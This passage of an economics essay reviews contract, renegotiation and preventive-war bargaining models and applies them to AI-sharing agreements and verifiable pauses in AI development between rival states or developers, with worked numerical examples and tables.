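Several economists have replied that simple contracts can still work. In Evans's (2002) *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*, one party sets the terms and the other gets an option to trade on them that never expires. They trade on those terms if both have invested as agreed. Otherwise they bargain again and reach an outcome that is worse for the party that fell short. Evans shows that both responses can be rational, so the parties can use the choice between them to reward or punish past behaviour. This assumes that past behaviour affects how people bargain, and Evans cites evidence that it does, some of it experimental. *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored* argues that, if the model treats the buyer's wasteful threats differently, a contract can achieve full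 efficiency by letting the buyer choose the product and then accept or reject it.

In Che and Sákovics's *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, the parties can keep investing while they bargain, and they need not underinvest if they are patient enough. This remedy may work poorly for competing AI developers, since a few months of delay could decide who leads.

### Can a contract cover what nobody can describe?

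Hart and Moore (1988) explained in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* that contracts often have gaps because the parties cannot describe future circumstances well enough for a court to verify later which ones occurred.

Maskin and Tirole challenged this explanation. The hold-up models assume that people can work out what they expect to earn, because otherwise they could not decide how much to invest. But people who can foresee their payoffs can write a contract about them, even if they cannot yet describe the goods. They can refer to future inventions by number and fill in the descriptions later. A's contract with the laboratory could say that the laboratory will describe its discovery once it has made one, that A may then buy it for 12 units, and that the two may not trade on any other terms. If A believed the last clause would hold, it would pay the 12 units.

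Their result has exceptions. If two future situations give the parties identical preferences over everything they could still do, a contract that relies on what the parties later choose or report cannot produce different outcomes in them. This matters if one situation leaves a party poorer and calls for an insurance payment, or is evidence that somebody worked hard and deserves a reward.

The main reply is Hart, Moore and Segal's argument that renegotiation can make elaborate contracts worthless even when the parties can describe everything. This again raises the question of whether courts could enforce a ban on later deals. In an imaginary dialogue by Tirole, one theorist points out that courts already imprison people even when society gains nothing from it after the crime, and another replies that the parties could register their new deal with a different court. Maskin and Tirole found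 conditions under which renegotiation does no harm, but these are stricter and include risk aversion on both sides and no limit on payments.

Moore concedes that after 25 years economists still had no watertight theory of why contracts are incomplete. Whichever side of the debate is right, rival states could not rely on Maskin and Tirole's contract, because they have no court to enforce a ban on renegotiation.

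### The price of a pause

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units with no court to enforce a deal, and both are still running AI programmes. If talks failed, A would get 60 and B would get 30. The surplus is 10, so splitting it equally gives A 65 and B 35. The deal requires B to pause its programme, and A pulls further ahead while B waits. The walk-away payoffs then become 90 and 5, as in the original example, and the split becomes 92.5 for A and 7.5 for B. B therefore loses 27.5 units by pausing. B would want at least that much in advance, because A could reopen any promise to pay later.

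In this example the pause adds nothing to the total, so A gains only what B loses and they have no reason to agree to it. Suppose instead that the pause prevents an expensive accident and raises the total to 120. Bargaining afterwards would give A 102.5 and B 17.5. B would still lose 17.5, but A would gain 37.5, so an advance payment from A to B of between 17.5 and 37.5 would leave both better off. Without any payment, B would agree to pause only if the pause raised the total to at least 155.

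A may not have the money until its AI starts earning. B could also take the payment and restart its programme, so A would probably prefer to pay in instalments while the pause lasts. B would lose less from a pause that was easier to reverse. If B kept its staff and data centres ready, the walk-away payoffs might move only to 70 and 20. B would then get 25 in later bargaining, so it would lose 10 by pausing.

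B is also better off if it still controls something A needs. Suppose B pauses but remains the only maker of a machine that A uses to produce its chips. B would still get 5 if talks failed, but A would now get only 60. The surplus is 35, and B ends up with 22.5, three times what it gets without the machine.

| B's position | A's walk-away payoff | B's walk-away payoff | A after bargaining | B after bargaining |
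|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its programme going | 60 | 30 | 65 | 35 |
| Pauses | 90 | 5 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| Pauses but controls an input A needs | 60 | 5 | 77.5 | 22.5 |

These figures assume that the parties split the surplus equally, which makes sense if they receive their walk-away payoffs while they talk, or if talks might collapse by accident. Schmitz describes another rule for cases where a party gets its walk-away payoff only by ending the talks for good. Each side then gets half of the total, unless one of them could do better by leaving. If so, that side gets its walk-away payoff and the other gets the rest. Under this rule, B would get 40 if it kept going and 10 if it paused without control of the machine. If it paused with control, it would still get 40, so control would protect it completely.

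Under the equal split, however, A would gain 15 units by finding a substitute for B's machine, so it would be willing to spend up to 15 on one, even though the substitute adds nothing to the total. Klein and colleagues expected similar waste from publishers, who might pay for standby presses they would not otherwise need. A leader with very capable AI might develop the substitute quickly. B's control is also weaker if its machines are on A's territory, where A could seize them, a risk foreign investors have long faced.

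## Agreements without a court: punishments that will be carried out

Two rival states have no court above them. International bodies can press a state to honour its treaties, but none can force it to, as the economist Scott Barrett notes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999). A sharing deal between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each state keeps it because it is better off doing so than breaking it. The states can try to achieve this by dividing the deal into many small exchanges, so that a state that cheats one year loses something in later years.

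But if carrying out the threat would hurt both sides, they may prefer to forgive the cheating and start again, just as A and B would waive a shutdown of both their data centres. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, worked out which agreements survive this temptation. They asked whether both sides would drop a punishment that they must carry out themselves, which is the same question contract theorists ask about terms that a court enforces.

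### A punishment that the victim wants to keep

Suppose A and B promise to give each other access to their newest models every year. If both deliver, each gains 3 units that year, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one delivers, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because in any single year each does better by withholding, whatever the other does, but both do better if both deliver than if neither does.

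Over many years, the result depends on the discount factor, δ, the value today of one unit received a year from now. Impatience and any chance that the relationship will end both lower δ. If the exchanges had a 40 per cent chance each year of stopping for good, δ could not exceed 0.6, however patient the parties were.

A and B might agree that if either ever fails to deliver, both will withhold forever. A cheater then gains 2 units in the year it cheats and loses 2 in every later year. The later losses are worth 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2δ/(1 − δ), which is at least as much as the 2 units gained if δ is at least 1/2. Neither side would resume delivering alone, because it would get 0 instead of 1.

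But both sides would gladly agree to end the punishment. After A cheats, each side faces 1 unit a year forever when it could have 3 by cooperating again, so B has good reason to accept an apology. Farrell and Maskin find it inconsistent to expect that two parties can cooperate and also that one lapse would stop them from ever doing so again. If A expects B to forgive it, the threat of punishment does not deter A from cheating.

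A better agreement requires the cheater to do penance. If A cheats, it must deliver the next year while B withholds, and then both resume delivering. If A refuses, it must do the same penance the year after.

| What A does | This year | Next year | The year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps delivering | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cheats, then does the penance | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Cheats, refuses for a year, then does the penance | 5 | 1 | 0 |

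If A cheats and then does the penance, it gains 2 units this year and loses 3 next year. Cheating doesn't benefit A if 3δ is at least 2, so the discount factor δ must be at least 2/3. Once A has cheated, it would gain 1 unit by refusing the penance for a year but lose 3 a year later, so A will accept the penance if δ is at least 1/3. B receives 5 units during the penance instead of the 3 it would get by forgiving A, so B has no reason to waive the penance. The agreement therefore works if δ is at least 2/3.

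The penance gives the cheater's loss to the victim, which is the same advantage a bond payable to B has over one that the bank destroys.

The possibility of renegotiation raises the discount factor needed for cooperation here, since permanent withholding would have worked at 1/2. A two-year penance reduces the requirement to about 0.58, the lowest discount factor at which A would still agree to serve both years. Farrell and Maskin report that Eric van Damme showed that renegotiation-proof punishments can support mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at every discount factor where any punishment can.

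A "year" in this example stands for the time it takes to discover cheating and respond to it. If the parties discount the future by 10 per cent per calendar year, the one-period penance works only if discovery and response together take less than about 3.8 years.

### Weak and strong versions

Farrell and Maskin call a self-enforcing agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if none of the positions it can lead to is worse for both parties than another of those positions. Permanent withholding fails this test, because after one party cheats, both would rather go back to the start. The penance passes, because the victim would lose money by going back.

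Even an agreement to withhold every year, whatever happens, passes the weak test, because the agreement contains nothing better to return to. Farrell and Maskin therefore call an agreement strongly renegotiation-proof if it is weakly renegotiation-proof and no other weakly renegotiation-proof agreement would be better for both parties at any point. The agreement to withhold every year fails this stronger test when A and B are patient enough for the penance. The penance passes because no arrangement could make both parties better off at any stage of it.

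Farrell and Maskin found that a division of the gains between very patient parties is weakly renegotiation-proof when each party faces a punishment that leaves it worse off than the agreement does, however it responds, and leaves the other party at least as well off as under the agreement. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found a mistake in a step of the proof, but the conditions still hold.

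A deal can be only so lopsided if its punishments must be ones the parties will carry out. Two firms that compete on price and agree to share a monopoly profit must each get almost a third of it. If one firm had only a tenth, the other could punish it for cheating only with a price war that left the punisher at most a third of the monopoly profit. The larger firm would rather forgive and keep its nine tenths. Firms that compete by choosing how much to produce can sustain shares as small as a ninth, because punishing costs them less. In the prisoner's dilemma this limit disappears, since the victim of cheating profits so much from the cheater's penance. Patient parties can then sustain any feasible division that gives each more than it could secure alone.

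Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, arrived at the weak test independently but strengthened it differently. Farrell and Maskin's strong test can rule out every agreement, as it does for the price-setting firms when they are very patient. Under Bernheim and Ray's test, a group of agreements can stand even if a rival group beats it, as long as the first group also beats the rival, directly or through a chain of comparisons. At least one group always passes. Farrell and Maskin doubt that passing would always persuade the parties not to switch to the rival group, since that group may pass the same test.

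In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, Pearce (1987) concluded that a punishment that hurts both sides can survive renegotiation if it is the only one available. If the parties cancel it and resume cooperation, the new cooperation depends on the same threat, which each has just seen the other agree to drop. They would therefore have to expect the new agreement to collapse too. Under Pearce's definition of renegotiation-proofness, the loss that renegotiation causes disappears as the parties become more patient.

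### When the leader can get 4 on its own

Now suppose A takes the lead and no longer needs B's models much. If both sides withhold, A gets 4 units a year and B still gets 1. The other payoffs stay the same.

The old agreement gives A 3 units a year. By withholding every year, A gets 4 if B also withholds and 5 if B delivers. B cannot push A below 4, so no punishment can make A keep an agreement that gives it 3, however patient A is. The penance would require A to accept 0 for a year in return for 3 a year afterwards, when it could get at least 4 every year by withholding.

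Some cooperation is still possible. The two could agree to both deliver in two years out of every five, with only B delivering in the other three. A would average 4.2 units a year and B 1.2, each slightly more than if both always withheld. Farrell and Maskin's conditions imply that patient parties could sustain this with renegotiation-proof punishments. But B can never average more than 1.5 units, half of what the original deal promised, because anything more would leave A with less than 4.

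The new deal is also more fragile. In a year when both are due to deliver, A still gains 2 units by cheating, but it can lose at most about 0.2 units a year afterwards. That loss deters A only if δ is about 0.9 or more. To keep its 3 units, the follower would have needed terms that limited how high A's payoff from mutual withholding could rise.

### Why broad treaties tend to be shallow

With more than two parties, punishing one cheater can hurt everyone else. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) extended the penance to treaties among many countries over benefits that nobody can keep from others, such as a stable climate.

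Suppose, in a simple version of his model, that there are 150 countries, and that each country that cuts its pollution loses 49 units but provides 1 unit of benefit to every country, including itself. If all of them cut, each gains 150 − 49 = 101. If one cheats, the agreement requires it to cut alone for a period while the other 149 stop. The punishers would then get 1 unit each from the cheater's cut, but they would get 101 each if they forgave the cheater and everyone cut again, so they will forgive it and the threat fails.

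The punishers will carry out the threat only if resuming full cooperation would give them no more than 1 unit, so in this version the number of countries can exceed the cost by at most 1. Barrett's general limit on the number of countries is (*b* + *c*)/*d*, where *c* is the cost of cutting, *b* is the benefit to a country that does not cut from each additional country that does, and *d* is the corresponding benefit to a country that cuts.

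| Cost of a cut | Most countries that can sustain full cuts | Gain to each country if all 150 cut |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 141 |
| 49 | 50 | 101 |
| 99 | 100 | 51 |
| 149 | 150 | 1 |

In Barrett's model, a fixed number of countries can all cooperate fully only when they would gain little from doing so. Two countries can always manage it if they are patient enough, but even three may not be able to.

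One objection is that states usually keep their treaties, and that few treaties include penalties. Barrett therefore built a second model in which every country that signs a treaty obeys it. In the version above with a cost of 49, fifty countries sign and gain 1 unit each, while the hundred outsiders gain 50 each without contributing. If a member left, the other 49 would gain nothing by continuing, so they would stop, and the country that left would lose its 1 unit. If an outsider joined, its gain would fall from 50 to 2. The limit is the same as before, because countries that keep their treaties are still free not to sign them.

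A treaty can also include every country by asking less of each. Barrett (2002), in *Consensus Treaties*, compared such "broad but shallow" agreements with "narrow but deep" ones and argued that countries will often do better with the broad kind. Fujita and Takashima (2016), in *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements*, give the formula for the most that each country can gain from a broad agreement. With 150 countries and a cost of 49, each gains about 3 units and makes only 3 per cent of the full cut. Each member gains more than the 1 unit it would get in the treaty of fifty, but the world as a whole gains much less, about 456 units instead of 5,050. When 195 states accepted the Paris climate agreement, Barrett (2015), in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, asked whether they could agree only because it required so little of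 them.

Payments between countries don't easily solve the problem either. Barrett argues that they have almost no effect on what a treaty can sustain, because the parties have to enforce the payments as well. Under the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, rich countries had their own reasons to stop using the chemicals. Making sure they paid poor countries to join was harder. An early sharing deal consists largely of such payments.

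Later work weakened the link between broad participation and shallow cuts. Froyn and Hovi (2008), whose model Fujita and Takashima review, let only some countries punish a cheater. With 150 countries and a cost of 49, 49 countries stop cutting for a period while the rest continue. The punishers save the cost of their own cuts and end up with 101 units each, as much as they would get by forgiving. They have no reason to agree to forgive the cheater, so all 150 countries can sustain the full cut. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (Asheim and Holtsmark, 2009) showed that this also works when countries can choose any level of cuts, provided they are patient enough and respond to cheating quickly.

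This solution depends on giving every punisher a veto over forgiveness. While the 49 punish, the other 101 countries, including the cheater, lose 49 units each. Those 101 could pay the punishers a small amount to stop, and both groups would prefer that. Farrell and Maskin doubted that their definitions suit agreements among more than two parties, because some of the parties might make their own deal.

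How far this applies to AI depends on what the parties share. If many countries agree to delay a dangerous kind of system, everyone benefits from each country's restraint, and members can punish a cheater only by giving up some of their own safety. If they share access to models or computing power instead, members can cut off one cheater and go on supplying each other. A deal between two leading powers also avoids the problem of having many members, but one of them may still become a leader that can get 4 on its own.

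### Do people really forgive so easily?

Helland and Hovi (2004), in *The Theory of Full International Cooperation*, tested Barrett's model on 40 students in Oslo. In each round, a player could keep a sum of money or contribute it to give everyone in the group 3 units. After every round, the game had a 90 per cent chance of continuing. According to the model, more players should contribute when contributing costs more, and group size should not affect how many do.

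| Cost of contributing | Contributors the model predicts | Average in groups of five | Average in groups of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 21 | 7 | not tested | 2.3 |

Contributions fell as the cost rose, and larger groups had more contributors. This might have been because the players couldn't work out who should contribute, so Helland and Hovi explained the solution to them and picked the contributors at random. In groups of five, the share contributing still fell from 54 per cent at the low cost to 16 per cent at the higher one. The players could not negotiate face to face, as diplomats do, so the experiment is a better test of Barrett's predictions than of whether people talk their way out of punishments.

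The theory also assumes that renegotiation is instant and uses no resources. Suppose A and B punish cheating by withholding from each other for two years, which deters cheating if the discount factor δ is at least 0.62. At δ = 0.9, cancelling the punishment at once would be worth 3.8 units to each of them. If new talks would take more than that from each side, or last two years, the punishment will run its full length even though both dislike it. Permanent withholding is harder to protect this way because cancelling it would be worth 20 units to each.

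Talks to end a punishment may well be slow. Fearon (1998) pointed out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that a long future makes a deal easier to enforce but also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms. Two patient powers might both want the punishment to end and still spend years arguing over what should replace it.

Asking for forgiveness can also be risky, because no court enforces the new agreement either. Farrell and Maskin describe a theory by Geir Asheim in which any party can insist on returning to the original terms. If A cheats and asks B for forgiveness, B can pretend to agree, cheat A in return, and then demand a return to the original agreement. That agreement prescribes no punishment for B, because neither side did what it required after A cheated. If B's response would hurt A more than the original punishment, A is better off not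 asking for forgiveness.

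## When power shifts: models of why a future leader's promises are not believed

Without a court to enforce the deal, a leader will keep only the terms that it benefits from keeping. The other side can foresee this while it is still strong, and may prefer to use its strength immediately rather than bargain later from weakness. Political scientists built models of this choice to explain preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival because the rival is growing stronger.

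According to Fearon, the declining state in such a war fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival can demand more, even if it does not expect an attack. Better information would not help, because in his model both states already know each other's strength and aims exactly, and both would like to avoid the losses from fighting. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so clearly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once Russia had grown stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy, and Russia would have been tempted to pursue one whatever its earlier intentions. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, though it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

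### Today's unit and tomorrow's

Suppose A and B have 1 unit to divide today and another tomorrow. B would win a war today with probability 0.7, but A is growing stronger. The winner would take both units, and each side would lose 0.05 units by fighting. The discount factor is 0.9, so tomorrow's unit is worth 0.9 today. If they are still at peace tomorrow, A makes a final offer, and B either accepts or goes to war.

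Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 1.9 − 0.05 = 1.28 units to B and 0.52 to A. If B waits, A will offer B tomorrow only what B could get by fighting then. A can compensate B with a larger share of today's unit, but it can give at most the whole unit.

| Fall in B's chance of winning | What B gets tomorrow | Share of today's unit B needs to stay at peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.695 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.785 |
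| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.965 |
| 0.34 | 0.31 | 1.001 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.055 |

If B expects its chance of winning to fall by more than about 0.34, it will fight even if A offers it all of today's unit. War wastes 0.1 units, so some peaceful division would always leave both better off. If the fall is 0.40, B would accept peace in return for all of today's unit and 0.31 of tomorrow's. A would keep 0.69 of tomorrow's unit, which is worth 0.62 today, more than the 0.52 it expects from war. But tomorrow A can offer 0.25 instead and B will have to accept it, so B does not believe the promise of 0.31.

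Raising each side's cost of fighting from 0.05 to 0.20 would increase the largest fall B tolerates only from 0.34 to 0.36. The effect is small because a costlier war is less attractive to B today but also lets A offer B less tomorrow. If B makes the later offer instead, B keeps what both sides save by not fighting. B would then tolerate a fall of up to 0.44 at a cost of 0.05, and would never attack at a cost of 0.20. A follower that expects to keep some bargaining power therefore has less reason to act early.

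### How large a shift is too large?

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* gives the general rule. It applies whenever two parties share a stream of gains, cannot bind themselves to future divisions, and can each use force that destroys part of the total to secure a lasting share. The force might be a war, a coup or a civil war.

Let *V* be the value today of everything the parties will ever divide. Let *a*₁ and *b*₁ be what A and B could each secure by force now, and *a*₂ what A could secure by force next period. The most that A can credibly leave to B is *V* − δ*a*₂, because A will never accept less than *a*₂ once it is able to take that much. If B can secure more than this by acting now, it will. Subtracting *a*₁ from both sides gives Powell's condition for a breakdown:

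δ*a*₂ − *a*₁ > *V* − (*a*₁ + *b*₁)

The left side is how much A's power grows in one period, and the right side is the bargaining surplus. Talks fail when the left side is larger.

In the two-period example, the surplus is 1.9 − 0.52 − 1.28 = 0.1, and Powell's condition gives a limit of 0.44. This is higher than 0.34 because under this condition A can make the most generous offer it could credibly keep, which gives B all of tomorrow's surplus. Between 0.34 and 0.44, the outcome depends on who has the bargaining power tomorrow.

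The rule is simpler when very patient parties divide an endless stream of gains. If war would permanently destroy a tenth of the gains, B attacks when its chance of winning is about to drop by more than 11 percentage points in one period. If war would destroy a quarter, the threshold is 33 points, and if it would destroy half, no shift is large enough to make B attack. Two nuclear powers might therefore let a very large shift happen without fighting, whereas less destructive uses of force, such as sabotaging data centres, could become tempting when a much smaller shift is coming, provided they also secured a lasting share.

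Fearon's model is less reassuring because it treats the damage from war as a fixed loss. To patient states, that loss is small next to an endless stream of gains, so almost any decline in their power can tempt them to attack. The difference between the two models matters for AI because, if the gains grow enormously and the damage from a conflict does not, that damage will look small by comparison, as a fixed bond does.

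A side that opens negotiations gives its rival the chance to strike first, which Powell treats as another sudden shift in power. If whichever side attacks first would win 56 times in 100, and war destroys a tenth of the total, then attacking first is worth 50.4 per cent of the total to each side. No peaceful division can give both sides that much.

The indivisibility of a prize, which might be a feature of lasting control over AI, also does little to explain why the parties fight. Powell argues that they could award an indivisible prize by a lottery with the same odds as a war and none of the damage. The obstacle is that the loser could still fight. An early sharing deal has the opposite problem, because the race picks the winner and the deal then requires the winner to give part of the prize back.

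Krainin (2017) showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* that slow shifts can also cause war if they continue for long enough. For example, in Powell's framework, suppose the stream is worth 100 units today, the discount factor is 0.99, and war destroys a tenth. A's chance of winning rises from 30 to 70 per cent in twenty steps of 2 points. No single step comes near the limit of Powell's condition. But after twenty periods A will be able to secure 63 units by fighting, which is worth 51.5 today, so peace can leave B at most 48.5. B can secure 63 by fighting now, so it would do better to fight at the start. A gradual lead in AI would therefore be safe only if it stopped growing before the total shift became too large, or if the weaker side cared little about the distant future.

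### Failure before anyone leads

The same reasoning can destroy an early sharing deal while the race is still open. Suppose A and B have agreed to split 100 units equally, but no court can enforce the deal, and both expect whoever leads to renegotiate the split to 92.5 for itself and 7.5 for the other. In the meantime they have 10 units to share. Either could start a conflict now, and each would have an even chance of winning. The winner would take all 110 units and each side would lose 5, so a conflict is worth 50 on average to each. For simplicity, both care only about average payoffs and do not discount the future.

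While A and B each have an even chance of leading, waiting is worth 55 to each and neither wants a conflict. Then A's research starts to go better. The table shows the most B can expect if A hands over all 10 units now, and the smallest guaranteed share for the follower that would keep B at peace.

| B's chance of leading | Most B can expect from waiting | Secure follower's share needed |
|---|---|---|
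| 50% | 60 | 7.5 is enough |
| 40% | 51.5 | 7.5 is enough |
| 30% | 43 | 25 |
| 20% | 34.5 | 33.3 |
| 10% | 26 | 37.5 |
| 0% | 17.5 | 40 |

Once B's chance of leading drops below about 38 per cent, nothing A can offer would stop B from acting. No leader has emerged at that point, nobody has broken the deal, and B might still win the race. The deal fails because B expects a later renegotiation. A guaranteed follower's share of 40 units would prevent this at any odds, even though it is less generous than the original 50.

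The result depends on B being able to change the outcome. If each side lost 40 units in a conflict instead of 5, fighting would be worth only 15 to B, which would then wait however poor its prospects. Some writers think that states will have such options. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and argues that pre-emptive war is a significant risk before one state develops it. Laboratory experiments have tested the general prediction that declining parties attack when promises do not bind.

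### Sharing things that make their holder stronger

A promise of money for public services and a promise of computer chips can cost the same but affect power very differently. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, because it feared he would use them to press for more. A war followed that both sides would have preferred to avoid, and Fearon thinks it may have happened partly because Stalin could not make a credible promise.

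Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that parties can agree to share things that affect their future bargaining power, even though one concession leads to another, if small transfers cause only small changes in strength. In the model, two states repeatedly divide territory, and each state's share determines its chance of winning a war in the next period. The same state proposes every division, and the other accepts or fights. They never fight, because the first state can always find a demand just small enough for the second to prefer giving way. The result is a series of small concessions, which the economist Thomas Schelling called "salami tactics".

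Where the concessions end depends on how strongly resources affect the chance of winning a conflict. Suppose A holds 60 per cent of the computing power that it and B share. If this would let A win a conflict 77 per cent of the time, B would do worse by fighting than by keeping its 40 per cent, so A can demand a little more. With 70 per cent of the computing power, A might win 93 per cent of the time, and can demand more again. B ends up with little or nothing, without any fighting. If 60 per cent of the computing power instead gave A only a 55 per cent chance of winning, B could credibly threaten to fight for a larger share, and the division would move back towards equality. Fearon calls the first case "offense dominance" and the second "defense dominance".

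Under offence dominance, a deal to share computing power would be unstable even if neither side broke it outright. A small early advantage would let one side negotiate a slightly larger share, which would strengthen its position for the next demand. Sharing things of little strategic use would be safer, although a state can often turn money into strength too.

In Fearon's model, fighting becomes possible when a small transfer makes a state's strength jump, as control of a mountain pass might. An AI equivalent could be the last batch of chips needed to train a decisively better system. The size of the jump required is disputed. Powell agrees that any jump can be enough if the state that wants more territory also makes the offers. If the other state makes them, and war destroys a tenth of the gains, he puts the minimum at about 11 percentage points, because the state making the offers gets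 the savings from peace, which help offset its loss of strength.

### Bargaining over power itself

Most of these models take the shift in power as given and let the parties bargain only over its results. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asked why the rising state would not limit its own growth, since a war would hurt it too. Fearon had already noted that a rising state might gain by giving up sources of strength, but did not develop the point. Chadefaux proved that if two states can freely negotiate over what makes them strong, they never fight, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been.

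In the two-period example, suppose A's growth would cut B's chance of winning by 0.40. A could dismantle enough of its forces today to limit the fall to 0.30. B would then accept 0.965 of today's unit and 0.35 of tomorrow's. A would get 0.035 today and 0.65 tomorrow, worth 0.62 in all, which is again better than the 0.52 it expects from war. This time B does not need to trust A. A will still demand everything it can get tomorrow, but it will be too weak to demand so much that B would rather fight today.

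This suggests that an early sharing deal would protect the follower better by limiting how far the leader can pull ahead than by promising a larger share. Chadefaux's example of such a limit is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States scrapped ships to slow a build-up that alarmed Britain. He suspects that the visible cases are a small part of the total, because states often hold back from growing when they expect a rival to react.

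Several of his exceptions would matter for AI:

- A state can give up tanks or territory, but usually cannot give up knowledge, training or experience. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because knowledge needs material resources to be useful. A leader that closed its data centres would indeed be weaker, but its researchers would still know how to build the system and could start again.
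- Some capabilities come in large units. A state either has its first nuclear weapon or does not, and the rising side may have to choose between giving up too little to reassure its rival and giving up so much that it becomes the one at risk.
- The source of power may also be the source of the gains. China, he suggests, might refuse to slow its economic growth merely to reassure its neighbours. AI companies and states would face this problem directly, because the computing power that worries a rival also earns the money they have agreed to share.
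- A concession to one rival weakens a state against all the others. If A slows down to satisfy B, it may lose ground to C, and fighting B can then become the cheaper choice.

Unequal patience can also lead to war, even when strength changes smoothly. The result that gradual concessions prevent war assumes that both states value the future equally, and Chadefaux showed that it can fail without this assumption. The most dangerous combination is a patient declining state and an impatient rising one. The declining state wants a large concession today to protect its position tomorrow, but the rising state will not give up present gains for a future it hardly values. Two AI developers might differ in this way if one needed revenue quickly to survive.

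Governments also have to stay in power at home. In 1930, Japan's prime minister Hamaguchi signed a naval agreement that nationalists regarded as treason, and someone tried to assassinate him that year. Powell describes a related case in which a faction chooses war because winning would help it stay in office. A settlement would be better for the country as a whole, but it would make the faction more likely to lose power, and the faction's domestic opponents cannot credibly promise to compensate it.

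### When one side may be advancing in secret

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to arm, not from economic growth. If a rival can see the decision, it can threaten to attack before the new weapons are ready. A state that expects this will not start the programme, so peace lasts even though the possible shift is very large. If the rival cannot see the decision, a state may try to finish in secret, and the rival, knowing this, may attack on suspicion alone. They use the model to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Iraq had no active programme to build weapons of mass destruction.

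Inspections play a different role in their argument than in Fearon's model, where both sides already know everything and still cannot agree. Which model fits AI depends on where the lead comes from. If it comes from a single decision, such as starting a huge training run, inspectors could expose it in time for the other side to respond. If it comes from years of faster growth in chips, energy and talent, both sides may see it happening but have no acceptable way to stop it.

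Powell shows that states may fight even without a shift in power if deterring each other is expensive enough. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that an endless effort to stay ahead of the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In a simple example, war would permanently destroy a tenth of two states' combined resources, while keeping the peace costs them 12 per cent every year. If both states are very patient, at least one will prefer war. An agreement that lets both disarm would save that money, but each must then pay to check that the other is complying.

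### A pause that becomes harder to keep

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan combines these problems in a model of an agreement to pause AI development. In the model, a leader and a follower both stop improving their most capable systems but continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same during the pause, but the supply of computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a country that starts to cheat later can advance faster.

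The follower begins six months behind. If it cheated on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader had stopped, because it initially makes 81 per cent of its progress by absorbing the leader's advances and has less left to absorb as it gets closer. If it cheated after 24 months, it would need only 5.74 months. The leader would have that long to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

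Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances and the other does not respond. If a country is caught cheating in time, both race. Compared with pausing, cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so inspectors need a chance of about 32 per cent of detecting it before the follower catches up. As the time available shrinks, inspectors must monitor more often to keep the same chance. Neither country will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5, because that is all it gains from pausing instead of racing.

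| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time is 6.89 months. Until then the two countries can sustain the pause, though mutual racing is always possible too. In Powell's account, a deal breaks down after a change in what each side could take by force. Here the visible capability gap never changes, so someone who watched only the gap would think the deal was as safe as when it began.

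Gan estimates that the countries could sustain the pause for longer, until month 25.5, if they also agreed to do the same amount of safety research and could verify it, because cooperation would then carry less risk. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to month 31.8, close to the end of the planned 36 months. The model stops applying at that point because the pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up, so month 31.8 is not a predicted date of collapse. Doubling the cost of monitoring would prevent the countries from starting the pause at all.

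Closely matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months from the first day. In that case, the countries could not sustain a pause at the original monitoring cost. This complicates early sharing deals, because similar prospects make both sides willing to sign but also make a secret advance more dangerous.

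The dates depend on illustrative inputs. Gan had no evidence for how much governments would value control over AI and chose the monitoring cost as an example. The main example also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If growing computing power let the leader secretly gain a decisive advantage faster, the follower would have less time, and the last safe date could move from month 18.9 to month 12.4. The model also assumes that the follower wins something decisive by passing the leader's frozen level. In Gan's simulation, a leader that ignored the follower's cheating for the full 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower's secret advance would not be decisive.

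The threat to restart the race must also be believable. Gan's main example assumes that racing carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe. In a separate, more dangerous simulation, racing from the start carries an 80 per cent risk, so the leader would rather keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating, and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to work, but by month 10.4 monitoring costs too much. The countries could therefore sustain the agreement for only about four months.

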